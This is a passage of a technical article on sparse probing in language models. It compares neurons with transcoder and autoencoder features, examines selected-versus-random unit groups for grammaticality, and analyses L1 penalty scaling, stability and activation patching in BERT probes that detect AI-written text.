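On the 113 tasks, neurons did better than transcoder features for every model and group size the researchers tried. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best neuron scored higher on 79 tasks, the best feature scored higher on 15, and they tied on 19. A second set of results in the paper shows a smaller gap for this model, 0.856 against 0.845. For each task, the researchers used the layer that did best on the test data, so all the scores for the 113 tasks are somewhat too high.

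On phrases, the transcoders did better in every comparison. The size of a group therefore depends on which units are counted, and neither kind of unit always gives the smaller group. In Qwen 3 8B, one neuron did about as well on the 113 tasks as four transcoder features. In Gemma 3 4B, it took eight neurons to match one transcoder feature on phrases. Counting neurons would therefore make phrases seem more distributed than counting features would, even in the same layer.

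Transcoder features and neurons also differ in what they respond to, even when both score well. For each phrase, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at the text on which the selected unit was most active. In Gemma 3 4B, this text contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and 0.0% of the neurons. They conclude that a probe can score well even if the selected unit doesn't represent the property. A low figure for neurons is to be expected from superposition, since each of the three "social security" neurons was often more active on other phrases. Groups of neurons could still represent the phrases.

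How the transcoder is trained matters too. Two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B had similar AUCs on the phrases, but the figure was 21.7% for one and 2.6% for the other. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of many small feed-forward networks. Neurons in these networks did much better on this test, with a figure of 20.1%. Researchers have begun to use k-sparse probes on such models. For example, *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) covers 58 properties of language, code and LaTeX.

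### Counting units by their effect on the output

Researchers can also count units by their effect on the model's output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for subject-verb agreement, the task that Lakretz and colleagues had used to find their number units. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the next word should be "have" rather than "has". They used gradients, rather than a trained probe, to estimate how much each unit contributes to the model's preference for the right verb form, and selected the units with the largest estimates.

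They then replaced the activation of every unit outside the group with its average and measured how much of the preference for the correct form remained. Suppose the correct form normally leads by 4 points, and by 0 when all units are at their averages. If it leads by 3.8 when only the selected units keep their normal activations, their faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. The reverse test sets the selected units to their averages and leaves the rest unchanged. If the preference disappears, the remaining units can't produce it on their own.

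About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons achieved nearly perfect results on both tests. This is stronger evidence than a probe can provide, because it shows that these neurons are nearly sufficient for the preference and also necessary for it. The number applies to sentences built from a few templates, and the method counts the same neuron separately at each word position, so there may be fewer than 200 different neurons.

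The count depended heavily on what the researchers treated as a unit. A feed-forward layer in this model has 14,336 neurons and 4,096 outputs, each a weighted sum of all the neurons' activations. Using the same gradient method for both, Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many outputs as neurons, although the outputs contain no information that the neurons lack. This is much like the rotation calculation, in which mixing the units raised the number of weights needed for a property from one to 64.

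With that gradient method, autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller groups than neurons, but the difference disappeared with a more accurate method. So even with the units fixed, part of the apparent advantage of learned features came from the method used to select among them.

### Features that change between training runs

Learned features have another disadvantage as units, because retraining the same autoencoder or transcoder from a different random start gives different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders with about a million features on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Only 22,000 of the features had a close match in a second run, and about half of those closely matched single neurons. Two thirds of the way through the model, in four sizes of Gemma 3, features that match a single neuron made up 58% to 83% of all feature activations, so counting active features in these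 layers is often close to counting neurons.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the features whose removal raises the model's loss most. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. They traced this to a single direction that accounts for 97% of the variation in the activations they studied. Each run reconstructs that direction from a different set of features. When they removed that direction before training, at least 73% of the top 50 features recurred in every affected model, but across all features the share stayed between 44% and 68%. The two Gemma 2 models they tested did not have the problem, and most of their top features recurred without the removal.

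Features that are more consistent between training runs need not make worse probes. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a method that learns such features. On the same 113 tasks, probes on its best one or five features did about as well as probes on the strongest autoencoders. Since quite different sets of features give similar scores, we can't use the scores to decide which features are the right ones to count. Two researchers who study the same model have the same neurons, because neurons are part of the network, but a count of learned features is only meaningful for one particular trained autoencoder or transcoder.

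## Grammaticality in Llama, Gemma and OLMo: selected units against random units

Wang and colleagues selected units for predicting whether a sentence is grammatical. The units are coordinates of the hidden states that one layer passes to the next, rather than the feed-forward neurons of the Pythia study. Gurnee and colleagues chose the number of neurons to keep before searching for them, while Wang and colleagues chose a percentage and compared each selected group with random groups of the same size.

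The research began with a dispute about the probability that a language model gives every sentence. A grammatical sentence can be improbable. For example, a long, correct sentence about a badly rusted key may never have been written before, whereas people often make the mistake in "The key to the cabinets are on the table". Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the hidden states carry a signal for grammaticality that differs from probability.

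### Spoiled sentences

The dataset contains 50,000 sentences from Wall Street Journal articles and Project Gutenberg books, along with a corrupted copy of each. A third of the copies have one to five random words inserted, another third have one to five words deleted, and the rest have five neighbouring tokens shuffled. For example, deletion turned "What is his usual food, Nelly?" into "What his , Nelly?" The originals are labelled grammatical and the copies ungrammatical. Some labels are wrong, since a sentence can still be grammatical after losing an adverb, but Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 classified about 94% of a sample of 5,000 copies as unacceptable.

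The probe uses the hidden state at the last token, when the model has processed the whole sentence. This token is usually a punctuation mark, but a random word can be inserted after the punctuation. In a sentence of 20 tokens, that should happen in about one in seven of the copies with insertions. A unit that only detects whether the last token is a full stop would therefore help somewhat in training, and a very small group might include such a unit.

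Wang and colleagues used six models trained only to predict text: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-3-7B. They tested the probes on sentences from elsewhere:

- BLiMP has 67,000 pairs that differ minimally, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself".
- CoLA has 10,657 single sentences with a label for acceptability, such as the unacceptable "Books were sent to each other by the students".
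- SyntaxGym has 2,412 sentences built around particular constructions, such as "The farmer near the clerks know many people".

None of these errors looks much like a random insertion or shuffle, so a probe that had learned to detect only those corruptions would do badly here.

### The full probe against sentence probability

Before selecting any units, Wang and colleagues trained a probe with a squared penalty on all units of the best layer. They compared its scores with the model's average log probability per token. On pairs, accuracy is the share in which the grammatical sentence scores higher. On unpaired sentences they used the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing. These ranges cover the 95% confidence intervals of all six models:

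| Test | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, pairs (accuracy) | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, unpaired (AUC) | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA (AUC) | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym (AUC) | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

The probe's lead over probability is larger on unpaired sentences, where probability also reflects how common the words are. On paired sentences, however, probability was more accurate than the probe in all six models for ellipsis (leaving out repeated words) and for pronouns such as "themselves". It was also better at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, such as "The actor won the award" from "The actor won the battle". One would hope for this last result from a probe that tracks grammar rather than meaning.

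A follow-up supports the distinction between grammaticality and probability. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, subtracted the average hidden state of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones and used the difference as a probe. They then trained the probe on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that tracked probability would have failed after this training, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any of the 25 models. They also centred the states separately for each token, so the probe could not rely on the identity of the last token.

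### Why the groups have 4 or 16 units

To select units, Wang and colleagues joined the last-token states of all layers into one vector per sentence. They fitted an L1 probe to these vectors and adjusted the penalty until 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1% or 0.5% of the weights were non-zero. Then they fitted a new probe to only the selected units, using an L2 penalty.

The length of the row is the number of layers times the width of a layer. For Llama-3.2-1B it is 16 × 2,048 = 32,768, and 0.01% of that is 3.3, which they round up to 4. The same calculation gives all the target sizes:

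| Model | Units in total | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32,768 | 4 | 17 | 33 | 164 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 59,904 | 6 | 30 | 60 | 300 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and both OLMo models | 131,072 | 14 | 66 | 132 | 656 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 150,528 | 16 | 76 | 151 | 753 |

The number of units the fit selected could differ from the target by up to 5%. For the smallest groups, 5% is less than one unit, so the number had to match exactly.

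Wang and colleagues set these sizes rather than measuring them. Gemma-2-9B has four times as many units in its smallest group as Llama-3.2-1B because it has 4.6 times as many units in total. If the researchers had probed Gemma-2-9B for verbs and for full stops with the same target size, both groups would have had 16 units. Their evidence is how well a group of a given size predicts grammaticality. Comparing how concentrated the signal is in two models would require fixing a score, such as an AUC of 0.70 on BLiMP, and finding the number of units each model needs to reach it.

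### Thirty random groups

A score for 14 selected units is hard to interpret without a score for 14 random units to compare it with. For each group size, Wang and colleagues therefore drew 30 random groups from all layers, trained a probe on each with the same squared penalty, and averaged the scores. The random groups also scored well, but the selected groups scored better, and their advantage grew as the groups shrank.

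This comparison is fairer than scoring the selected group alone, and the units were selected and tested on different data, so the advantage isn't just a close fit to the spoiled sentences. But we should expect the gap to grow as groups shrink whenever some units are better than others. Suppose that most units of a model shift by 0.2 standard deviations on ungrammatical sentences, that 50 units shift by 0.6, and that all vary independently. The best 14 units then classify 87% of sentences correctly, and a typical random 14 about 65%. With 656 units, the best group reaches 99.9% and the random group 99.5%. The 50 better units are as good as before, but the random group now combines enough weak signals to do almost as well.

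An average over 30 groups also doesn't show how much they differ. If the selected group beat all 30, that would be stronger evidence than if it beat their average, because a group chosen at random would come first among 31 only about 3% of the time.

The random groups also differ from the selected ones in which layers their units come from. Early layers probably contain less information about the grammar of a whole sentence, and a random group draws from them as often as from any others. Some of the selected groups' advantage could therefore come from choosing good layers rather than good units within them. Comparing them with random groups that have the same number of units from each layer would show whether it does.

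In an earlier study of single layers, *言語モデルの内部表現における文法情報の局所性について*, Sato, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) selected the 40 units in each layer of Llama3-8B that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical BLiMP sentences. Up to layer 15, matching these 40 took at least six times as many random units from the rest of the layer. It took about six times as many between layers 15 and 25, and three to six times as many after that. Units within a layer therefore differ in how well they distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

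Sato and colleagues conclude that grammatical information is localised, but from layer 15 on the localisation appears fairly mild, because matching the selected units takes only about six times as many random units, or fewer. If units are independent, six times as many give √6 ≈ 2.4 times the separation between the two kinds of sentence, and less if they share noise. In these later layers, the best 1% therefore separates the sentences at most about 2.4 times as well as a random 1%, and about 240 random units can replace it. The advantage may be larger in the earlier layers, where six was only the lower limit.

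### The last layer

Wang and colleagues selected units from many layers, with a high concentration in the last layer. This seems odd at first, because their full probes worked best near the middle, at layer 11 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 18 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B.

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so a coordinate often has nearly the same value before and after a layer. The 131,072 units of Llama-3.1-8B are 4,096 coordinates, each recorded at 32 layers. An L1 probe selects among these near-duplicates, and small differences can determine which layer it takes a coordinate from. Counting each coordinate 32 times also makes the percentages look more extreme. Fourteen units are 0.01% of the total, but 0.34% of the 4,096 coordinates if they are all different coordinates.

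That could explain why the selected units are spread over layers, but not why they are concentrated in the last one. The last layer might spread its information across more units, so the probe needs more of them. This would fit another result from Sato and colleagues, whose sparse probes could discard fewer units in later layers. A layer's large share of the selected units would then suggest that its signal is less compact.

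The last layer also prepares the prediction of the next token. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, traced coordinates with extreme values in this layer to the prediction of frequent words. A selected unit there might reflect the model's next-token prediction after a garbled sentence, which could correlate with grammaticality without representing it.

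### Widespread or localised

Wang and colleagues consider the signal to be distributed across most layers, because random groups of units do well. They also suggest that grammaticality can potentially be localised to a handful of neurons, since about ten selected units work well too.

Both can be true if "localised" means that a handful of units is enough to read the property, but not if it means that only those units carry the signal. The random groups are good evidence against the stronger claim. The sentiment unit was similar. It predicted sentiment well by itself, but so did the other 4,095 units together. Removing the selected units and searching again, as one would for duplicate French neurons, would show how many such groups there are.

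It is also hard to treat these units as places where something could be located. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain that every layer reads the hidden state through one matrix and writes to it through another. If one rotated the hidden state and adjusted these matrices to compensate, the network would compute the same outputs, but an L1 probe might need a different number of units. Elhage and colleagues rotated a model this way, after a small change to its normalisation step, and its loss hardly changed.

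In trained models, some coordinates behave differently from others, although in theory there is no reason for a single coordinate to mean anything. In a model of 200 million parameters, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. When they trained models with random rotations between the hidden state and the layers, the extremes disappeared from the hidden state and the models performed just as well. They tentatively attribute the extremes to Adam, the training algorithm, which scales each weight's update separately.

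If grammaticality aligns with a few coordinates in Llama or Gemma, this may also be a by-product of training that the network doesn't need. Wang and colleagues could check for this alignment by mixing the coordinates at random before the selection, as Gurnee and colleagues did with neurons. If 14 mixed coordinates did as well as the original 14, the original ones would have no special connection to grammar.

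### Removing units for grammar

Wang and colleagues did not ablate the units they selected, so their study can't show whether the models use them. A related experiment suggests that removing so few units might have little effect. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of unit in seven other models. For each of BLiMP's 67 types of error, they found the 1% of units whose activation size differed most reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They set these units to zero and measured how often the model still gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair.

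Removing these units lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 for a random 1%. The models therefore rely on some of these units, but to very different degrees. The drop was 20.91 points in Gemma-3-4B and 0.76 in DeepSeek-LLM-7B. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing 860 units lowered accuracy by only 3.92 points. Removing four units from the closely related Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in the grammaticality study, would probably not lower it much more.

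The groups also varied with the type of error. Groups for different kinds of agreement overlapped a good deal, but no unit in any model belonged to all 67 groups. "Ungrammatical" may be a union of many narrower properties, like "is an athlete" in the Pythia study. If so, a few units that predict it well on average could still miss whole types of error.

Even if removing units affects ungrammatical sentences, it may also affect grammatical ones. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) removed autoencoder features that were more active on ungrammatical sentences. They reasoned that if these features detect errors, removing them should make ungrammatical sentences more probable without changing the probability of grammatical ones. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, removing 15 features raised the log probability of ungrammatical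 sentences by 0.26 on average, but it also raised that of grammatical sentences by 0.23. Removing random features lowered both by about 0.02. Across six models and 13 groups of errors, only one group in one model passed all their tests.

A good experiment would be to hold the 16 units in Gemma-2-9B at their average values and measure the probabilities of both sentences in each BLiMP pair. If the units were specific to grammar, the ungrammatical sentences would gain more probability than the grammatical ones, and holding 16 random units from the same layers at their averages would have no such effect.

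## AI-written text in BERT: how stable the group is and what replacing it shows

Comparing a selected group with random units shows whether the group is unusually good, but not whether another sample of texts would have led to the same group. Blicharz and Grunwald checked this by repeating the selection 15 times for each of six properties. They also varied the penalty and the number of texts, so their results show how much the group size depends on both.

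Each of the six properties is whether a particular AI model wrote the text. The models are GPT-4, GPT-2, MPT, Mistral, LLaMA and Cohere. For each model, Blicharz and Grunwald took 3,750 of its texts and 3,750 human ones from RAID, a benchmark for detectors of AI writing. The texts include news, book passages, reviews and Reddit posts. They ran the texts through BERT with its weights fixed, and the probe used the 9,216 coordinates recorded at the marker that precedes every text.

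### Fifteen fits for each generator

Blicharz and Grunwald split a generator's 7,500 texts into five equal parts, fitted an L1 probe to four of them, and repeated this until they had left out each part once. They did this for three random splits, always with C = 0.005, which gave 15 fits on 6,000 texts each. They call a unit stable if at least 12 of the 15 fits selected it. For comparison, they trained probes with a squared penalty on all 9,216 units and on the stable units alone. The last two columns give the accuracy of these probes in percent:

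| Generator | Units per fit | Overlap between fits | Stable units | Selected at least once | All units | Stable units only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74 | 0.76 | 60 | 106 | 98.8 | 97.2 |
| GPT-2 | 85 | 0.67 | 60 | 146 | 95.9 | 91.3 |
| MPT | 61 | 0.74 | 52 | 94 | 97.2 | 94.4 |
| Mistral | 58 | 0.72 | 45 | 99 | 97.1 | 93.4 |
| LLaMA | 64 | 0.76 | 48 | 91 | 98.6 | 96.0 |
| Cohere | 72 | 0.75 | 62 | 113 | 90.5 | 86.5 |

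The Jaccard overlap between two groups is the number of units they share divided by the number that are in at least one of them. For GPT-2, an overlap of 0.67 means that two groups of 85 units share about 68. Two random groups of that size would share fewer than one unit on average.

So the selection is far from arbitrary, but two fits on the same split share three quarters of their training texts, and groups from entirely separate texts would probably overlap less. The measured accuracy of the stable units is also slightly too high, because every test text helped select them in most of the 15 fits.

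Even with the penalty and the number of texts fixed, the group for GPT-2 has 60 units if one counts only the stable units, 85 in an average fit, and 146 if one counts every unit that any fit selected. The order of the generators also depends on the method of counting, since GPT-2 has the largest group in an average fit but Cohere has the most stable units.

The 12-of-15 rule can also leave out useful units. Suppose one of two near-duplicates enters 8 of the fits and the other enters the remaining 7. Neither is stable, although every fit needed one of the two. For GPT-2, 86 units entered between 1 and 11 of the fits, and an average fit included at least 25 of them. Some of these units may be substitutes for one another.

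### Stability selection

The 12-of-15 rule resembles stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) introduced in *Stability Selection*. They run a selection method such as the lasso on about 100 random halves of the data and keep the variables selected in at least a set fraction of the runs, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

One test of stability selection used data on 4,088 genes in 115 samples of bacteria. The values of all but six genes were shuffled across the samples, so the shuffled genes could predict the outcome only by chance. A lasso with its penalty tuned by cross-validation still selected 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled.

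Meinshausen and Bühlmann also prove a limit on the expected number of false selections:

expected false selections ≤ q² / ((2t − 1)p)

Here p is the number of variables, q is the average number selected from a half-sample, and t is the cut-off. With Cohere's 72 units per fit, a cut-off of 0.8 and 9,216 variables, the limit is 72² / (0.6 × 9,216) = 0.94, so on average at most about one of the 62 stable units would be a false selection.

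This guarantee does not apply to the BERT study. Each fit used 80% of the texts instead of a random half, so the fits agree more easily. The proof also assumes that the irrelevant variables are interchangeable, but some BERT coordinates correlate with informative ones and others don't. Finally, a "false" variable is one outside the true group, and a probe on hidden units has no true group to recover.

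Using halves would not require many more fits. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) describes a variant that runs the selection on both halves of each split, and the limit then holds even with a single split. More splits would still give a better estimate of how often each unit is selected.

### From 13 units to 642

Before the main analysis, Blicharz and Grunwald tried six values of C with six sample sizes. For each combination they drew 15 samples of N texts and fitted an L1 probe to each. These are the average group sizes for Cohere:

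| C | N = 500 | N = 1,000 | N = 2,000 | N = 3,500 | N = 5,000 | N = 7,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 21 | 35 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 2 | 21 | 42 | 57 | 88 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 19 | 50 | 85 | 117 | 172 |
| 0.02 | 21 | 51 | 102 | 164 | 225 | 327 |
| 0.05 | 61 | 122 | 226 | 352 | 472 | 642 |

Every row of the table uses the same model (BERT), property and kind of text. With 7,500 texts, raising C from 0.001 to 0.05 increases the group from 13 units to 642. With C at 0.005, raising the number of texts from 1,000 to 7,500 increases the group from 2 units to 88.

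Both changes lower the penalty strength λ. The study used the scikit-learn library, whose guide *Linear Models* gives the quantity to minimise as the average log loss plus the sum of absolute weights divided by C times the number of examples. (With unequal example weights, their sum takes the place of that number.) In the notation used so far,

λ = 1 / (C × n)

where n is the number of training texts. The underlying solver leads to the same formula. Fan, Chang and colleagues (2008), in *LIBLINEAR*, write the quantity as the sum of absolute weights plus C times the summed loss, and dividing this by C × n gives the version with λ. Blicharz and Grunwald print the penalty with an extra factor of ½, which appears to be a slip, since neither the scikit-learn guide nor the solver's documentation has it.

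If λ determines the group size, combinations with the same C × N should give groups of the same size. They do. A product of 10, or λ = 0.1, occurs four times in the table:

| C | N | Units | Overlap | Texts that two samples share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 500 | 21 | 0.19 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 19 | 0.31 | 10% |
| 0.005 | 2,000 | 21 | 0.47 | 20% |
| 0.002 | 5,000 | 21 | 0.71 | 50% |

Products of 50 give groups of 122 and 117 units, and products of 100 give groups of 226 and 225. The formula also explains why the main fits for Cohere selected 72 units on average, rather than the 88 selected in the grid. The main fits used the same C but trained on 6,000 texts instead of 7,500, so λ was 0.033 instead of 0.027.

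The four groups of about 20 units differ greatly in stability, though. Two groups of 21 share about seven units with 500 texts and about 17 with 5,000. Part of the increase comes from better estimates of each unit's pull, the rate at which raising its weight reduces the loss. But Blicharz and Grunwald drew all the samples from a pool of about 10,000 texts, so larger samples also had more texts in common, and the two effects can't be separated using the grid.

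### Choosing the penalty

Blicharz and Grunwald chose C = 0.005 and N = 7,500 because these gave the best overlap for the least stable generator among settings that selected at least 50 units. With 7,500 texts, C = 0.002 gave higher overlap for all six generators but selected only 33 to 44 units. If they had required 30 units instead of 50, the same rule would have chosen C = 0.002, and the published groups would have been about half as large.

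A different problem with very weak penalties is that units unrelated to authorship can enter the group by chance. In a sample of n texts, half of them human, the starting pull of a standardised unrelated unit has a typical size of 0.5/√n, which is 0.0058 for 7,500 texts. At C = 0.005, λ is 0.027, or 4.6 times as large, so hardly any unrelated unit could enter by chance, even out of 9,216.

At C = 0.05, λ is only 0.0027, and about 64% of unrelated units would have a large enough starting pull to enter the group. The pulls shrink as other units enter and the errors get smaller, so most would stay out. But many of the 642 units for Cohere could still have been selected by chance.

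Keeping C fixed while adding texts eventually causes the same problem, because λ shrinks as 1/n while the chance pulls shrink only as 1/√n. According to scikit-learn's *Scaling the regularization parameter for SVCs*, theoretical work on L1 methods assumes a λ proportional to 1/√n, which would shrink at the same rate as the chance pulls.

### Why 500 texts selected nothing

At C = 0.005 and N = 500, the groups were empty for all six generators, although probes on all the units could detect AI text with at least 90% accuracy when given more texts. These settings give λ = 1/(0.005 × 500) = 0.4. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, a standardised unit has a starting pull of Δ/4, where Δ is the difference between its averages on the two kinds of text. The unit enters the group only if this pull exceeds λ, which requires Δ to be above 1.6.

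The largest possible Δ is 2, for a unit that takes one value on all human texts and another on all AI texts. A unit with a Δ of 1.6 would classify about 91% of texts correctly by itself if its activations were normally distributed within each class. No unit in BERT reached a Δ of 1.6, so every weight stayed at zero. In the main fits, a Δ of 0.13 was enough for the first unit to get a nonzero weight.

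Scikit-learn can calculate this threshold in advance. In *_bounds.py*, Losi gives the smallest C that allows a non-empty model as 2 divided by the largest absolute value of the sum of y × x over the examples, where y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. For balanced, standardised data, that sum is nΔ/2, so the smallest C is 4/(nΔ), which is the same as λ = Δ/4. The extra factor of ½ in the BERT paper would halve this C, so the code also confirms the formula for λ.

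Empty groups have a perfect overlap of 1.0 in the published grid because two empty groups are identical. Blicharz and Grunwald mark these cases as degenerate. Without a minimum group size, a search for the most stable setting would have returned one of them.

### Units ranked one at a time

Blicharz and Grunwald tested whether the L1 groups are just the best individual units. They scored each unit by its own AUC for telling AI texts from human ones, and kept the units with an AUC above 0.7 or below 0.3 that also passed a significance test. The overlap between these units and the L1 groups was only 0.05 to 0.19, and they conclude that the two methods select mostly different neurons.

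But the Jaccard overlap is always low when one group is much larger than the other. Even if all 61 L1 units for MPT had been among the 784 that passed the AUC test, the overlap would have been only 0.08. The sizes and overlaps are enough to work out roughly how many units the groups share:

| Generator | L1 group | AUC group | Overlap | Units in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74 | 491 | 0.13 | 64 |
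| GPT-2 | 85 | 86 | 0.10 | 15 |
| MPT | 61 | 784 | 0.05 | 43 |
| Mistral | 58 | 238 | 0.15 | 38 |
| LLaMA | 64 | 308 | 0.14 | 45 |
| Cohere | 72 | 38 | 0.19 | 17 |

For four of the generators, about two thirds to nearly nine tenths of the L1 units are also good predictors by themselves. The L1 probe mostly selected from the strong units and left out hundreds of others that would have repeated the same information. For GPT-2 and Cohere, most of the units it selected are weak predictors alone, so they must improve the prediction in combination with others.

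### Different generators, different units

GPT-4 and GPT-2 each have 60 stable units, with none in common. Mistral and Cohere share 21 units, the most of any pair. The four generators trained to follow instructions generally share more units with one another than with GPT-2 and MPT, which had no such training. They also have 30% to 36% of their stable units in BERT's last layer, compared with 13% for GPT-2 and 4% for MPT. Blicharz and Grunwald treat a link between these patterns and instruction training as a working hypothesis, since they tested only two generators without that training.

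Some of the units respond to the style of the text. For each generator, the strongest correlation between a simple text statistic and any of the ten stable units with the largest weights was between 0.41 and 0.54 in absolute value. The statistic was usually average word length. Activation rose with word length for GPT-4 and fell for Cohere. These correlations account for at most 29% of the variation, so word length is only part of what the units respond to.

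In another experiment, which used all 11 generators in RAID, Blicharz and Grunwald selected units without texts from one family of generators and then tested them on that family. Probes on 91 to 125 stable units were right 76% to 94% of the time, compared with 89% to almost 100% for probes on all units. These accuracies are better evidence that the units are useful than those in the first table, because the units were selected without texts from the test generators.

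λ was roughly the same in this experiment as before, because the training sets were several times larger and this offset the lower C. The paper describes the penalty as tighter because C was 0.001. The number of stable units again rose with the number of training texts. There were 91 with the smallest training set, which left out the four GPT models, and 125 with the largest, which left out only LLaMA.

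### Replacing the selected activations

Blicharz and Grunwald's main test used activation patching. They replaced a human text's activations on the selected units with those of an AI text of the same kind, such as another news article. They then gave all 9,216 activations to the squared-penalty probe, which they had already trained and kept fixed, and counted how often its classification changed from human to AI. They repeated the test with 20 random pairings of texts, with random groups of units of the same size, and in the opposite direction.

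In a separate test, ablation, they replaced the selected activations with their averages over the training texts. The table shows flips as a percentage of texts, and the loss of accuracy from ablation in percentage points:

| Generator | Human to AI | Random units | AI to human | Random units | Loss from ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.23 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 | 3.13 | 0.32 | 2.41 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
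| MPT | 1.52 | 0.14 | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Mistral | 1.73 | 0.12 | 1.35 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| LLaMA | 1.07 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Cohere | 8.15 | 0.79 | 5.74 | 0.77 | 1.06 |

Replacing the selected units changed answers on human texts from "human" to "AI" 10 to 16 times as often as replacing random units did, but about 92% to 99% of the answers still stayed the same. The effect doesn't seem to come from just a few units in the group. For Cohere, replacing the five units with the largest L1 weights changed the answer for 0.58% of the human texts, and replacing the whole group, which has about 14 times as many units, changed it for about 14 times as many texts.

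Ablation had almost no effect except on Cohere's texts. These are the hardest to tell from human ones, so more of them lie near the probe's decision boundary. Random replacements also changed the classification of more texts from Cohere than from any other source.

Blicharz and Grunwald call the signal "easy to inject, hard to erase". Part of this contrast comes from the tests themselves. Suppose AI texts score 6 on average and human texts −6, with a standard deviation of 3 within each class. The probe classifies a text as AI if its score is above zero, and is wrong 2.3% of the time. Suppose also that the selected units account for 2 of the 12 points between the averages.

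Replacing a human text's activations with an AI text's raises its score by 2 on average, so the average human score becomes −4 and the error on human texts rises to 9.1%. Replacing them with the overall average, which lies midway between the classes, moves each class's average score by only 1 point, and the error on human texts rises to 4.8%. Accuracy on human texts therefore falls by 6.8 points in the first test and 2.5 in the second, even though the units contribute the same amount to the probe in both.

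### A second probe, not BERT

Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the selected neurons are causally sufficient to drive AI predictions and partly necessary to maintain them. These predictions come from the second probe. BERT processed each text once, and a program stored the activations. Each replacement changed the stored activations, which then went straight to the probe. Changing a coordinate in layer 3 therefore had no effect on the values for layers 4 to 12, which BERT had computed from the original text.

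The probe adds up its inputs after multiplying each by a weight. Replacing a group therefore changes its score by exactly

sum over the group of (weight × (new activation − old activation))

In the paper's worked example, replacing 62 activations of a human-written news article with those of a Cohere article raised the score from about −5.0 to 0.6, and the probability of "AI" from 0.007 to 0.654. Anyone with the weights and the two lists of activations could calculate this result without running BERT.

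A unit can thus flip the answer if the probe gives it a large weight and its activation differs between the texts, even if BERT never uses it. Replacing mere correlates with large weights would flip answers much more often than replacing random units, although Blicharz and Grunwald argue that this difference rules out mere correlates. The two probes also learned from the same texts, labels and activations, so units that helped one were likely to matter to the other.

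For this reason, random units are a weak comparison. For GPT-4, more than 400 units outside the L1 group passed the AUC test. If replacing 74 of those flipped as many answers as replacing the L1 group did, the L1 group would have no special role even in the probe.

It isn't obvious what would count as BERT's own prediction that a text is AI-written. Its developers trained it to fill in hidden words and to judge whether one passage follows another, so it has no output for authorship. Lakretz and colleagues set their number units to zero while the network was running and measured the network's own choice of verb. A comparable test would change the selected coordinates while BERT reads a text and check whether its word predictions change.

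### How redundant the signal is

The paper argues that thousands of other units carry the same signal and make up for the missing ones, and that the selected group is only one of several that would suffice. The ablation results support this account of redundancy, but only for what a probe can read from BERT. For five generators, the probe lost at most 0.11 points without the group, even though its remaining weights stayed fixed. The other 9,100 or so units must therefore be enough to tell human and AI texts apart.

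Some of this redundancy comes from recording the same 768 coordinates at 12 layers, which creates near-duplicates, as in the grammaticality study. When the program replaced a coordinate at one layer, close copies could remain at the next. The BERT probe also received activations that the network had computed with the removed units intact, as did the probes that Donnelly and Roegiest trained without the sentiment unit.

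Replacing the AUC groups is a harsher test. The paper lists a loss of 6.90 points for MPT's 784 units and describes it as the effect of replacing all the other units. That description is probably wrong, because the losses listed beside it for the L1 groups are identical to those from replacing the L1 units themselves. If the AUC losses also came from replacing the groups themselves, the probe was still right about 90% of the time after replacement of the 784 units that individually best separated MPT's texts from human ones.
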